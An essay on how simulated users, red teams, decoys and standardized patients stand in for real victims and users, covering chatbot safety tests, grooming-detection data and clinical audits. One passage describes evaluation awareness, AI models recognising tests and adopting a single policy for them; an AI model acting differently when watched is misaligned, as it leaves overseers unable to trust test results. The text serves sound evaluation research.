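# How well red teams, decoys and simulated users stand in for real harmful interactions

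## What a stand-in is and what it is supposed to measure

In safety testing, a stand-in is a person or program that takes the place of a real victim, patient, user or attacker so that testers can learn how another party, the target, behaves. The target may be an AI model, a doctor or a sexual offender. Much of the published evidence on chatbot safety comes from such tests, because it is hard, and usually wrong, to arrange a real crisis or attack.

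*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested how safely chatbots talk with adolescents aged 13 to 17 about mental health. Clinicians wrote 106 cases, each with a description of the teenager's situation, an opening message and a list of facts that might come out later. A language model (a program that generates text, here GPT-5.6 Terra) then played the teenager. It was told to text as a teenager would, in short, casual messages, and it based each one on the chatbot's last reply and the next checkpoint in the case. A conversation ran for up to 20 exchanges. A second language model, the judge, then read the transcript and marked the chatbot against 22 safety criteria, such as how it handled an indirect hint of suicide. The 18 chatbots went through 32,555 such conversations in total. The main output is a failure rate, which is the share of conversations or replies in which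 the chatbot behaves badly.

Mock and colleagues recorded how 18 chatbots answered another language model that simulated a teenager. They state that no adolescents took part or checked the simulated replies, though clinicians rated some of them for realism. Yet they write in one caption that comparing failure rates "shows where chatbots fail teens", and most readers will take the rates that way. Applying the results to real teenagers may be sound, but it is an inference, and the large number of conversations does little to support it. Thirty thousand conversations reduce random error, but if the simulated teenager writes differently from a real one, that difference is present in all of them.

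### The kinds of stand-in

The teenager in that study is a simulated user, meaning a language model instructed or trained to write the user's side of a conversation. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots treat deluded and distressed users, the simulator receives an instruction at every turn based on how far the distress has gone. In the first phase, the simulated user is not in crisis. The simulator has to make flat requests, such as asking for a show to watch, never remark that a chatbot is replying, and let tiredness or loneliness slip out gradually. The simulated user's behavior therefore partly reflects the researchers' theory of how distressed people approach a chatbot. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulated users often also give feedback on how the conversation went. Evaluators frequently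 assume, without much checking, that simulated users both converse and give feedback as a person would.

A red team stands in for an attacker. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security. In AI, the term covers people or programs tasked with making a system fail before real users or attackers do. Much of the work is jailbreaking, which means rewording a harmful request or changing the system's settings until the model complies.

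A decoy is an adult or a program posing as a potential victim to draw out an offender. Police officers and volunteers do this in online chats with adults who seek children for sex. A standardized patient is someone who has learned to present the same medical case in the same way to every clinician. The standardized patient is "unannounced" when the clinicians do not know which of their patients is the standardized one.

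Actual tests mix these kinds. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers used new accounts linked to a parent's account, wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts and disordered eating, and checked whether an alert reached the parent. They posed as the potential victim, as decoys do, while looking for failures, as a red team does. The institute then gave the product a single risk rating for all children under 18, based on more than 4,000 prompts.

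The main reason for using stand-ins is ethical, since nobody may put a suicidal fifteen-year-old in front of an untested chatbot to see whether it fails. Stand-ins also protect privacy, because records of real conversations about such things contain details that people never agreed to share. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) recommends simulators where real user data is scarce or sensitive, and also because experiments with them are cheap and repeatable. Repeatability matters because a simulated teenager can bring the same problem to 18 chatbots, whereas a real one would come to the second chatbot already changed by the first.

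*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) grants that interaction with real people at the scale of modern evaluations is slow and expensive. It treats the match between simulation and real use as a separate problem, which arises when simulation is used to save that time and money. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also raises a fairness concern, because evaluations with simulated users often treat users as a homogeneous group and overlook differences in how people talk to AI systems.

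The natural way to check a stand-in is to run a smaller set of cases with real people, called a validation sample, and measure how far off the stand-in is. For the most dangerous conversations, the ethical objection to using real people rules out this check too.

### Four claims that a test can support

The weakest claim is that a failure can happen, and one reproducible transcript is enough to support it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a reproduced harmful output settles whether the model can produce it at all, which no clean result can do. The stand-in needs hardly any realism here. A typical teenager might never type the message, but it is enough that some user could, and that the tester did not rely on access that users lack.

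A clean result, meaning one with no failures, is harder to interpret. Kaur works through the case of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts has about a 59% chance of showing no failures in a run of 520. For a model that fails half as often, the chance is 77%, so a clean run does little to distinguish the two rates. A clean run would be strong evidence against a failure rate of one in a hundred, because a model with that rate would produce one less than 1% of the time. This arithmetic accounts only for chance. It assumes that the prompts resemble real use, which a stand-in does not guarantee.

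The next claim is that one system is worse than another. Red-teamers usually base it on the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing and that the observed rates must be valid measurements of them. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares survival after two years on one treatment with survival after three years on another. The equivalent in red teaming is to try each request once on one system, but many times on the other and keep the best attempt. If the procedure is the same for both systems, the claim requires only moderate realism. A stand-in can be quite unlike real users and still rank two systems correctly, as long as it distorts both results by about the same amount. It might not do so if, for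 instance, a simulated user made from one company's model happens to suit that company's chatbots.

A claim about how often the failure happens in use is more demanding. It requires test cases in roughly the same proportions as among real users, and a target that behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Kaur stresses that an observed failure rate depends on the model and also on the method of eliciting failures, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the way of sampling, so the rate can change while the model stays the same.

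The last claim, about how much harm follows, requires evidence of what people do after the conversation. A stand-in cannot provide this evidence, however lifelike the conversation, because it is not the person at risk.

### A formula for the real rate of harm

Several authors have proposed ways of getting from the first kind of number to the last. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, multiply the failure rate on a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) by the prevalence of such requests in real use, and bring in severity when they want an estimate of risk. Benchmarks, they observe, report only the first of these quantities. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, splits expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of that harm, and insists that each factor needs its own evidence.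 Written as a sum over types of conversation, and with severity left aside, the common idea is this:

real rate of harm = Σₓ q(x) · m(x) · h(x)

Here x is a type of conversation, such as one in which a fourteen-year-old hints at self-harm and turns down an offer of help. The factor q(x) is the share of real conversations of that type, m(x) is the chance that the target behaves badly in one of them, and h(x) is the chance that harm follows if it does. The formula multiplies the three for each type and adds up the products. Without h, the sum is the failure rate in real use. A test's raw failure rate differs from that rate because it replaces q with the test's own mix of cases and m with the chance that the target behaves badly towards a stand-in.

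The formula gives minor and grave harms the same weight, so an estimate of total damage needs a further factor for severity. It also counts only harm that results from a failure. Srivastava notes that harm can occur without one, as when a chatbot correctly helps with a polite letter that the sender then uses in a fraud.

**The mix of cases.** A stand-in distorts q when its conversations differ from those in real use, or appear in different proportions. Clinicians who write cases draw on what they have met in practice, as Mock and colleagues acknowledge, and a teenager who never reaches a clinician may talk to a chatbot about other things. Red teams depart from the real mix on purpose. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), their main aim is to cover a system's entire "harm surface", and for a team that achieves this, rare conversations make up a far larger share of the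 test than of real use. This is sensible for finding failures, but it makes the resulting percentage a poor estimate of how often users meet them.

The wrong mix can also spoil a comparison between systems, as an example with invented figures shows:

| Type of conversation | Share of the test | Share of real use | Chatbot A fails | Chatbot B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager states the problem plainly | 80% | 20% | 10% | 4% |
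| Teenager only hints at it | 20% | 80% | 20% | 30% |

In the test, A fails in 12% of conversations and B in 9.2%, so B looks safer. In real use, A fails in 18% and B in 24.8%. The table's failure rates for each type of conversation are correct, and the error comes only from how much weight the test gives each type. Evaluators who know the real shares can reweight the results, but they can't account this way for types of conversation that the test never included.

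**The target's behaviour.** The factor m goes wrong most obviously through detection, when the target recognises or suspects that it is facing a stand-in. A doctor who suspects that a visit is a test may take more care over it. An offender who suspects a decoy may leave the chat, so the remaining transcripts over-represent less wary offenders. In AI models, detection is called evaluation awareness, and researchers measure it by the model's stated reasoning or its ability to tell tests from real use. Kaur describes a consequence that makes detection worse than ordinary noise. If a model infers that it is being tested and adopts one policy for the whole test, extra prompts add little information, because every answer depends on the same decision.

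Even if the target does not detect the stand-in, m can be wrong. A simulated teenager may be more articulate or forthcoming than a real one, and the chatbot may do better simply because the message is easier to understand.

The judge in a typical test reads only the text and doesn't see its consequences. Red-team exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), so they don't show whether a user could have put that content to use. If a chatbot gives a teenager bad advice, a friend may step in before it does harm, or no one may, and the transcript could be the same either way. Yu and colleagues, who built a small benchmark on adolescents' mental health, went further than most in accounting for real use. They combined failure rates with estimates of how many young people ask chatbots for mental health advice, how often, and on which platform,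 but they say the resulting indicator does not estimate the probability of harm or the number of people harmed.

### Why errors accumulate in a long conversation

In a single question and answer, the tester almost entirely determines x, the type of conversation. In a conversation of twenty exchanges, x develops along the way and depends partly on the user's replies.

Mock and colleagues ran a conversation up to a chosen point, copied it, and continued each copy with a different reply from the simulated teenager, who might accept an offer of help in one copy and decline it in another. Because the copies were identical up to that point, a later difference in failures can be attributed largely to the reply. Accepting and declining help can be compared only if the chatbot offers it, so a chatbot that never offers help can't be included in that comparison.

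One unrealistic reply from a simulated user can affect the rest of the conversation, because the chatbot responds to it and the simulated user responds in turn. The two may end up in a conversation that no real user would have had. If at each of twenty turns the simulated user has a 5% chance of writing something that no real person in that position would write, and these slips are independent, only about 36% of conversations would have no slips. Some slips will be harmless, but others will skew many conversations in the same direction. For example, a simulated teenager who gives in too readily shifts many conversations into the types that chatbots handle easily, which changes q as well as m.

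Evaluators can avoid part of this through replay, in which they give a new model the opening of a real past conversation and score its reply. The user's words are genuine up to that point, but no one knows how the user would have responded to the new reply, because the real user was answering a different model.

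## Decoys and real victims in online grooming transcripts

In grooming, an adult wins a child's trust in order to sexually abuse the child. Decoys pose as children to target offenders. Much online grooming happens in writing, so researchers can compare what offenders wrote to decoys with what they wrote to real children. The comparison puts no child at risk, because the police already hold the real conversations.

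### Where the public transcripts come from

Most public transcripts come from the Perverted Justice Foundation, an American volunteer group founded in 2002. Its volunteers posed as minors in chat rooms and waited for adults to contact them. If a conversation turned sexual, they kept it going and worked with the police towards an arrest, usually after the adult had arranged a meeting. After a conviction, the foundation posted the transcript on its website. It ended its decoy operations in 2019.

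Researchers came to rely on these transcripts because they could get little else. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) describes them as the only public source known to its authors. It acknowledges that the "victim" in them is an undercover adult, but argues that they can still serve as a starting point for building software. Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) found in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* that nearly all work on detection still used data derived from the same website. They knew of one exception, a study of chats from an online game for children, but its data were not public. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of the field, still counts the decoy collections among the key datasets, but warns that they may miss the tactics of real offenders.

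Psychologists have relied less on decoys. Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021), in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*, reviewed 32 journal articles on online grooming. Sixteen drew on real victims, ten on volunteer decoys, one on police officers and five on a mixture. Articles that drew on real victims did not always use their chats, and at least one of the 32 used children's testimony.

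Many computer scientists got the decoy transcripts through a 2012 competition at PAN, a series of shared tasks in text analysis. Entrants had to pick out the sexual predators in a large collection of chats. The organisers took the grooming chats from Perverted Justice and the harmless ones from public chat channels and from Omegle, a site that pairs strangers. They cut each chat wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes, which produced about 222,000 segments, 2.58% of them from grooming chats. According to *A Novel Way of Identifying Cyber Predators* (2017), the training data had over 97,000 users, including 142 predators, and the test data had over 218,000, including 254 predators.

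PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012) reports that the best entry scored 0.93 out of 1 at identifying predators. The score combines precision (the share of flagged users who are predators) with recall (the share of predators flagged), and gives precision more weight. Entrants did much worse at picking out the incriminating lines. The best score there was 0.48, on a similar scale that gives recall more weight.

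Even a score of 0.93 is weak evidence that a program can detect grooming. Vogt and colleagues point out that every grooming chat in the collection involves a decoy and no harmless chat does. A program could therefore score well by learning how decoys write and flagging whoever is talking to one. The test chats have the same flaw, so we can't tell from the score whether this happened.

### A comparison of sixty transcripts

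Ringenberg and colleagues compared decoy chats with real ones using 60 transcripts of chats with convicted offenders. Twenty were with Perverted Justice volunteers, 20 with police officers posing as minors, and 20 with real minors. American police agencies supplied the last two sets. The researchers marked the lines for stages of grooming and for 14 tactics taken from the psychological literature, then counted the chats in which each tactic occurred.

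Chats with volunteers averaged 1,425 lines, compared with 523 for chats with real minors and 257 for chats with police. Psychologists had predicted that stings would be shorter than real cases, because a decoy wants a quick arrest. The police chats fit that prediction, but the volunteers' chats were nearly three times as long as the real ones. This is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample, since the 497 complete Perverted Justice chats that Vogt and colleagues used average 2,075 messages.

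Most chats in all three groups contained every stage of grooming. Six of the 14 tactics, however, differed significantly in how many chats contained them:

| Tactic present in the chat | Volunteers | Real minors | Police | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age difference acknowledged | 95% | 35% | 90% | < 0.001 |
| Sexual history discussed | 95% | 50% | 75% | 0.006 |
| Personal compliments | 100% | 65% | 83.3% | 0.011 |
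| Willingness tested | 85% | 55% | 25% | 0.001 |
| Phone calls discussed | 75% | 55% | 25% | 0.006 |
| Control handed to the other person | 100% | 75% | 70% | 0.03 |

There was no significant difference in the other eight tactics, which were coercion, sexual violence, bragging, role play, talk of images, talk of video chat, negative remarks about one's body, and negative remarks about one's life.

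On three tactics, Ringenberg and colleagues found that police and volunteer decoys differed more from each other than either group did from real minors, who fell in between. They had expected the two groups to be similar, since both are trained adults pretending to be children. Offenders tested the willingness of 85% of the volunteers but only 25% of the officers, brought up phone calls with 75% of the volunteers and 25% of the officers, and handed over control to 100% of the volunteers and 70% of the officers. A correction based on volunteer decoys could therefore make police transcripts a less accurate guide to conversations with real minors.

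### How much of the difference is due to the decoy

Chance alone does not explain six significant results in the table, since 14 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.7 false positives on average. But the paper reports no correction for the number of tests. Only the results for age difference and willingness remain significant under the strictest common correction, which divides the threshold by 14.

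The individual percentages are also imprecise. The 35% for real minors is seven of 20 chats, which is compatible with a true share of about 18% to 57%. The police figure for compliments cannot come from 20 transcripts, so it must be based on a different number of transcripts.

Small groups weaken the negative results even more. If a tactic occurred in 50% of real chats and 70% of decoy chats, a comparison of two groups of 20 would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. The eight tactics without a significant difference may therefore differ too, so the results don't show that decoys reproduce them correctly.

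Length is a more serious problem, because a tactic has more chances to appear in a longer chat. Willingness, phone calls and the handing over of control were most common with volunteers, whose chats were longest on average, followed by real minors and then police, whose chats were shortest. Differences in length could produce that pattern even if offenders used the tactics at the same rate per line. Length does not explain the results for age difference, sexual history and compliments, which were least common with real minors even though the police chats were only half as long. Of the six results, only the one on age difference both holds after the correction for multiple tests and cannot be explained by length.

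The contrast between 35% and 95% may be due as much to whether the two people already knew each other as to the use of a decoy. Ringenberg and colleagues note that the real victims often knew the offender already, so both sides could be aware of the age gap without mentioning it. Decoys always talked to strangers, and strangers in chat rooms exchange ages at the start.

Chats between offenders and real children who did not know them would help to separate the two. Powell, Casey and Rouse (2021), in *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats*, studied 38 such cases from two Australian police organisations. In all 38, the offender learned the child's age from the exchange, usually by asking. However, an offender can learn a child's age without acknowledging the age difference, and these cases all ended in conviction, which is easier to obtain when the chat proves that the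 offender knew the child's age. Even so, the cases suggest that talk of age is common when real children chat with strangers, and that decoys differ less from such children than the 60 transcripts imply.

Gaps in the records also affect the comparison. The police transcripts rarely covered the whole interaction. Some began partway through, some stopped when the officer had enough evidence, and others ended when the conversation moved to another service. The average of 257 lines is therefore too low, and the police percentages probably are too. Volunteers sometimes referred to phone calls whose content is missing.

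Finally, one person did most of the coding. Two annotators practised on three chats and then coded six more, agreeing on over 80% of the annotations. One of them, a specialist in child exploitation, coded the remaining 51 alone. An expert who expects decoys to differ from victims, and can probably recognise a decoy from the text, may be more likely to find the expected differences.

### Why a decoy changes the conversation

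The study describes differences without isolating their causes, but the circumstances of a sting suggest several.

A decoy wants written evidence that the adult knows the child's age and has a sexual intention. Ringenberg's *The DVL in the Details*, a Purdue University doctoral dissertation that compares decoys, officers and victims, observes that decoys therefore respond positively where a person would normally find the exchange awkward or inappropriate. In the 60 transcripts, volunteers and officers also pressed vague offenders to be explicit, which the real minors did not do. As a result, the offender's messages contain more plain statements of intent than the same offender would have written to a child, and a detection program learns to look for those statements.

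**Limits on what a decoy may start.** According to the dissertation, decoys and officers may not make the first contact, propose a meeting or begin a sexual conversation. Real teenagers are not bound by this rule, so decoy transcripts can't show how often the young person takes these steps. The rule also gives decoys and officers a reason to encourage the other person to bring up sex or a meeting, because they need the evidence but can't raise either subject themselves.

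**Training.** Perverted Justice trained its volunteers but published little about how, and police forces train their own officers. The two groups developed different habits. Officers gave vague answers to direct questions about meetings and sex, while volunteers, like real victims, responded more positively. Ringenberg and colleagues suggest that offenders changed tactics after vague answers, which would help explain why they tested the willingness of so few officers.

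All of this assumes that offenders adapt to the person they are talking to, and an experiment supports that assumption. *The Relevance of Targets' Sexual Knowledge* (2023) reports on two chatbot decoys that posed as 13-year-old girls in 23 chat rooms and held 319 conversations with adults. The scripts were the same except for the reply to sexual questions. With one of the two replies, the odds that the adult continued the conversation and the odds of a request to meet were both twice as high. Conversations lasted 46 minutes on average with that reply and 32 with the other.

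One scripted reply thus had a large effect on what the target did. The experiment can't show which decoy was closer to a real child, because no real child took part. Its designers also based the chatbots' scripts on the Perverted Justice transcripts, so the chatbots may have reproduced any unrealistic habits of the volunteers.

Even if decoys imitated children perfectly, sting transcripts would still be a biased sample of offenders. A volunteer decoy's transcript becomes public only if an adult approached a stranger in a chat room, stayed long enough to incriminate himself and was then convicted. The public transcripts therefore exclude offenders who already know their victims, those who lose interest early and those who leave because they suspect a decoy. Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2024) have studied this last reaction in police chats.

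Decoy transcripts may miss many offenders. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) notes that the Perverted Justice data contain hardly any conversations with offenders who invest little time and soon turn to another victim. In the Australian cases, Powell and colleagues put 20 of the 38 offenders in a group that spent little time with each child and had little interest in meeting. Only 16 of the 38 said they wanted to meet in person, whereas a typical volunteer sting was aimed at a meeting. The Australian cases, like the Perverted Justice ones, all ended in convictions, so neither set shows the true proportions of each type of offender.

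The decoy's goal, rules and training change how a given offender behaves, which is the factor m in the formula for the real rate of harm. Selection changes the mix of conversations, q. If researchers knew the real mix, they could correct for selection by giving more weight to the types of offender whom stings rarely catch, but this would not remove the decoy's influence on the conversations themselves.

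### Coercion that decoys do not provoke

Decoy transcripts may also lack some kinds of behaviour almost entirely. In *Deceptive Identity Performance*, Chiang and Grant (2018) analysed conversations between one British offender and 20 real victims. They labelled each stretch of text by what the writer was trying to achieve, as they had done a year earlier with decoy chats from Perverted Justice. Forceful persuasion and extortion appeared in the conversations with victims but had been absent from the decoy chats. They attribute this to the offender having to deal with "real distrust and real rejection". A decoy who wants the conversation to continue gives an offender little reason to use either tactic.

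All 20 conversations involve the same man, who had pleaded guilty to charges that included blackmail, so extortion was bound to appear in his chats, and his case cannot show how common it is. Powell and colleagues suspect that the new categories came from a more sophisticated method of analysis. That seems less likely, because Chiang and Grant had applied much the same method to the decoy chats.

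Schneevogt, Chiang and Grant (2018) ran a better test in *Do Perverted Justice chat logs contain examples of Overt Persuasion and Sexual Extortion?*, searching 622 decoy chats for coercion. They found that forceful persuasion was rare and that extortion did not occur. The earlier absence of coercion is therefore unlikely to be due to a small sample of decoy chats, but the real-victim side of the comparison still relies on a single offender.

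The Australian cases partly fill that gap. In about 15% of the coded passages from 38 offenders, the offender dealt with a child's resistance, sometimes by applying pressure and sometimes by apologising or soothing. Managing reluctance was evidently a routine part of these conversations and not peculiar to one man.

The 60 transcripts showed no significant difference in coercion between the groups, but this is compatible with the finding on extortion. Ringenberg and colleagues recorded whether coercion occurred at all in a chat, their definition also covered milder forms, and 20 chats per group are too few to detect anything but a large difference. Extortion is a narrower category, and its complete absence from 622 chats is stronger evidence. Decoy data probably include mild pressure but badly underrepresent the most threatening behaviour.

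### Whether detectors trained on decoys work on real chats

No published study appears to have measured how much accuracy grooming-detection software loses when it is trained on decoy chats and tested on conversations with real victims.

*A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of decoys and real victims. Bihani and Rayz trained language models to sort passages of four messages into moderate, significant and severe risk, according to how many grooming tactics human annotators had found in them. They built separate models for chats with police, real victims and volunteer decoys. On a scale from 0 to 1 that balances precision and recall, the models scored about 0.71 on police chats, 0.68 on real victims' chats and 0.60 on decoys' chats. The gap between decoys and real victims was widest for significant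 risk, at about 0.27 for decoys and 0.42 for real victims.

Bihani and Rayz question training on decoys because of these differences. But each model was trained and tested on passages from the same group, so the scores show only how hard each group's passages are to classify. A model trained on decoys might score above or below 0.60 on real victims' passages.

A companion study weakens the evidence even for the ranking. Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, had a model predict a numerical risk score, again separately for each group. Overall, the average squared error was slightly lower for decoys (3.2) than for real victims (3.4). For severe-risk passages, it was highest for real victims (9.1), compared with 7.8 for decoys and 6.6 for police. Both studies also used passages from chats already known to be grooming,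 and sorting these is easier than finding grooming among harmless conversations.

However, both studies found that the models did badly when offenders wrote indirectly, without explicit sexual language. If decoys draw out explicit statements, a detector trained on their chats will have too few indirect examples to learn from, and will probably miss more real cases than its test score would indicate.

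Decoy chats also differ from real victims' chats in wording. In Bihani and Rayz's data, 31% of the words in decoy chats were outside the models' vocabulary, compared with 21% in chats with real victims. Virginia Tech's *PJ vs IGDD Datasets* compares the Perverted Justice transcripts with Instagram conversations that real teenagers donated to research. It reports that the volunteer decoys' language closely resembles that of the offenders they were talking to and differs greatly from that of real teenagers.

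The obvious interpretation is that adults pretending to be children still write like adults. But Virginia Tech gives no figures, and the paper is still in preparation. The comparison also mixes the effect of using decoys with the effects of period and platform, because slang in chat rooms differed from slang on Instagram. People who chat with each other for a long time may also come to write alike, whatever their ages.

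A direct test would train one detector on decoy chats and another on an equal number of real ones, then run both on real chats that neither had seen. It would also need harmless conversations involving real teenagers. Without them, a detector could succeed by recognising young people, much as one trained on the PAN data could succeed by recognising decoys. The main obstacle is that police agencies hold most of the real grooming chats and cannot simply publish them.

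### What decoy transcripts are still good for

Decoy transcripts are still good evidence of what an individual offender did. Someone who proposes a meeting to a decoy believes a child is reading, so the proposal is genuine. The transcripts can therefore show that a kind of behaviour exists. They are also the right data for studying stings, including which habits make a decoy unconvincing. Chiang and Grant suggest that undercover officers could use comparisons of decoys with real victims to respond more as a real child would.

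Decoys, like simulated users, are useful in experiments because an experimenter can change one reply and hold the rest constant. This let the chatbot study measure the effect of a single answer, which no collection of real cases would have allowed. Its finding that offenders react strongly to such a change is probably sound, although the size of the effect may differ with real children.

Decoy transcripts are adequate for early development of detection software and for finding gross errors. Vogt and colleagues say their models are not ready for use in real situations, though their best system scored 0.89 on a dataset built from these transcripts. Ranking two detectors on decoy chats is risky because the one that relies more on the decoys' own habits would gain an advantage that disappears in real use.

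The data are weakest on frequency. They cannot show what share of offenders want to meet, how often children resist, or how often offenders respond with threats. Chiang and Grant doubt decoy data only for "some research questions", which plainly include these. A parent or platform that relied only on the 622 decoy chats to learn about grooming would have no reason to prepare for extortion.

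## What standardized patients measure well and what they miss

Standardized patients follow the same script with every clinician and gain nothing from how the clinician responds, whereas decoys in grooming cases improvise and need the other person to incriminate himself. Health researchers send standardized patients unannounced into ordinary clinics to learn how clinicians treat people when the clinicians believe no one is checking. Researchers have had half a century to find out where this method works and where it fails. *Simulated patient methodology applied in health services research* (Pachanov, Könsgen and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such study to 1973 and identifies 163 reports published from 2004 to 2023, excluding studies confined to pharmacies.

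### From script to score

*How to do (or not to do)… using the standardised patient method* (King, Das and colleagues, 2019) explains how to run a standardized patient study in low- and middle-income countries. Researchers first choose a condition that a healthy person can feign safely. Wounds are practically impossible to fake, and conditions that require hospitalization would put the actor at too much risk. Tuberculosis also once seemed unsuitable, but later studies used it successfully.

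Before any visit, the researchers define correct treatment, usually from national guidelines. They then write a script with a short biography covering age, job and family, and an opening line such as "Doctor, I have a cough and some fever". The script also has answers about other details, such as weight loss, which the actor gives only if the clinician asks.

King and colleagues warn that trainee standardized patients who have learned about the disease are tempted to steer the clinician towards the right diagnosis rather than hold back information. This would ruin the comparison, because clinicians' choice of treatment depends heavily on how much the patient tells them.

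Remembering details and sticking to the protocol matter as much as staying in character, so professional actors are not always the best recruits. Local recruits can catch mistakes in the script. In one Tanzanian training session, the draft had the patient say she had never had an HIV test. The trainees pointed out that no clinician would believe this of a woman with children, because antenatal clinics there test almost everyone. Researchers also check the recruits' own health, because a recruit's real asthma could lead a clinician to dismiss tuberculosis. Preparation can take weeks. The World Bank's *Feigning illness to improve care* describes a project in India in which 22 people trained for an average of 150 hours each before making 926 visits to 305 providers.

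During the visit, the actor gives the opening line, answers questions, declines invasive tests with a rehearsed excuse and buys any medicine the clinician prescribes. Soon afterwards, the actor or a supervisor fills in a checklist of the clinician's questions, examinations, diagnosis and prescriptions. The score may be the share of recommended actions the clinician took, or simply whether the treatment was correct.

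How well providers appear to perform depends greatly on how strictly correct care is defined. King and colleagues give the example of 765 visits to Indian providers without a medical degree by actors portraying symptoms of tuberculosis. If ordering a relevant test is enough, the providers managed 17.0% of the visits correctly. If they also had to discuss the illness with the patient and give no harmful or unnecessary drugs, the figure falls to 0.9%.

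### Why researchers call it a gold standard

Every clinician sees the same case, so unusually difficult patients cannot explain a low score. The researchers also know the correct diagnosis because they invented the illness. If an actor describes a viral sore throat and leaves with an antibiotic, the researchers can call the prescription a mistake. With a real patient, they would first have to establish what was wrong. Using actors also avoids the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being observed, as long as the clinician doesn't realise the patient is an actor.

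Medical records are a poor substitute for standardized patients. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) compared American clinicians' notes with secret recordings of 217 visits by actors. In the early visits, 18% of the items checked were tasks that appeared in the notes but not in the recording.

An actor who fills in a checklist from memory could make mistakes. Luck and Peabody (2002), in *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, tested this in four primary care clinics in California. Actors wearing hidden recorders played eight cases, including diabetes, depression and heart failure. After each visit, the actor marked 35 to 45 items as done or not done. A trained reviewer then filled in the same checklist from a transcript.

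Across 40 visits and 1,258 items, the actor and the reviewer agreed 91% of the time. The actors correctly ticked 95% of the things the doctor had done according to the recording, and left blank 85% of the things the doctor had not done. About two thirds of the disagreements favoured the doctor, probably because the actors were told to give the benefit of the doubt. The effect on the scores was small, as the percentages imply that the doctors did about 60% of the items and the actors credited them with about 63%.

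Luck and Peabody had to leave out another 287 items from physical examinations because an actor can see them but an audio recording can't capture them. Video can also miss much of a consultation. Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009), in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, cite a study in which it captured a median of only 48% of the content.

Luck and Peabody conclude that well-trained standardized patients may deserve to be called a gold standard. Their data support this for the accuracy of the actors' reports, since the actors' checklists agreed with recordings of the visits. But that agreement can't show whether doctors treat actors as they would real patients. The doctors reported spotting the actor in 27 of the 40 visits, so an accurate checklist may only record how a doctor behaves towards a known actor.

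### Thirteen comparisons and no winner

In *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, Aujla, Chen and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies from low- and middle-income countries that directly compared ways of assessing care. They found no method clearly superior and reject the label of gold standard. Observers can change the behaviour they are recording. Patients interviewed as they leave tend to remember that the clinician listened to their chest, but are much less likely to know whether the clinician washed their hands. Actors posing as patients cannot simulate a pregnancy or an injury. Aujla and colleagues recommend choosing the method to suit the question, or combining several.

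Only three of the 13 studies used standardized patients, so the evidence on them is limited. Two of these, from Malawi and Kenya, compared the actors' reports with open observation of the same clinicians. Agreement on individual items ranged from 37% to 95%. However, the actors and observers attended different consultations, so a disagreement might mean that one method was wrong or that the clinician had treated two patients differently. The Malawian actors also claimed to have a sexually transmitted infection but lacked its visible symptom, and in five of 20 visits they slipped away before the end.

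Very few studies have compared standardized patients with the alternatives in a way that could rank them, so we can't conclude that the methods are equally good.

### Two differences in one comparison

The third study, from Benin, shows how hard such a comparison is to interpret. In 2002, researchers surveyed 55 health facilities twice within about two months. In the first survey, women made 54 covert visits, each bringing a healthy child and describing a scripted illness. In the second, observers openly sat in on 185 consultations with sick children. Both surveys recorded whether health workers followed international guidelines for treating sick children.

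Care looked better under open observation than in covert visits, by a median of 16.4 percentage points across the measures of quality. The differences ranged from 1.7 points in favour of the covert visits to 61.1 points in favour of the observed ones.

The Benin researchers treated the covert visits as the gold standard and read the difference as the bias that observation introduces. But the surveys differed both in whether an observer was present and in what kind of patient the health worker saw:

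| | Observer present | No observer |
|---|---|---|
| Real patients | Benin, Tanzania | Tanzania |
| Standardized patients | | Benin |

The covert and real patients differed in ways that could affect the scores. The actors' children were healthy, so an examination would not have confirmed the fever the actors described. The actors were also instructed to mention the fever, but to mention diarrhoea only if the health worker asked. More than half of the carers of real children with diarrhoea brought it up themselves. A health worker who never asked would therefore miss the diarrhoea in every covert visit but in fewer than half of the real cases. When the researchers excluded the diarrhoea measures, the median gap fell to 12.9 points.

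Only 24 of the 89 health workers appeared in both surveys, and for those 24 the median gap was 7.8 points.

One result suggests that being observed caused much of the gap. The median gap was 29.7 points for health workers who had trained in the guidelines and 3.1 points for those who had not. Only someone who knows the recommended steps can perform them for an observer. If the healthy children and the reticent script had caused most of the gap, untrained workers should have shown a larger gap than they did. The samples were small, though, and for the treatment of fever the contrast between trained and untrained workers was reversed.

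In *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* (2006), Leonard and Masatu studied how observation affected clinicians treating ordinary patients in Tanzania. They interviewed patients who had just left a consultation, some before a research team arrived to observe the clinicians and others after. The quality of care that patients reported was steady before the team arrived, rose by 13 percentage points when it did, and fell back to about its earlier level between the 10th and 15th consultation.

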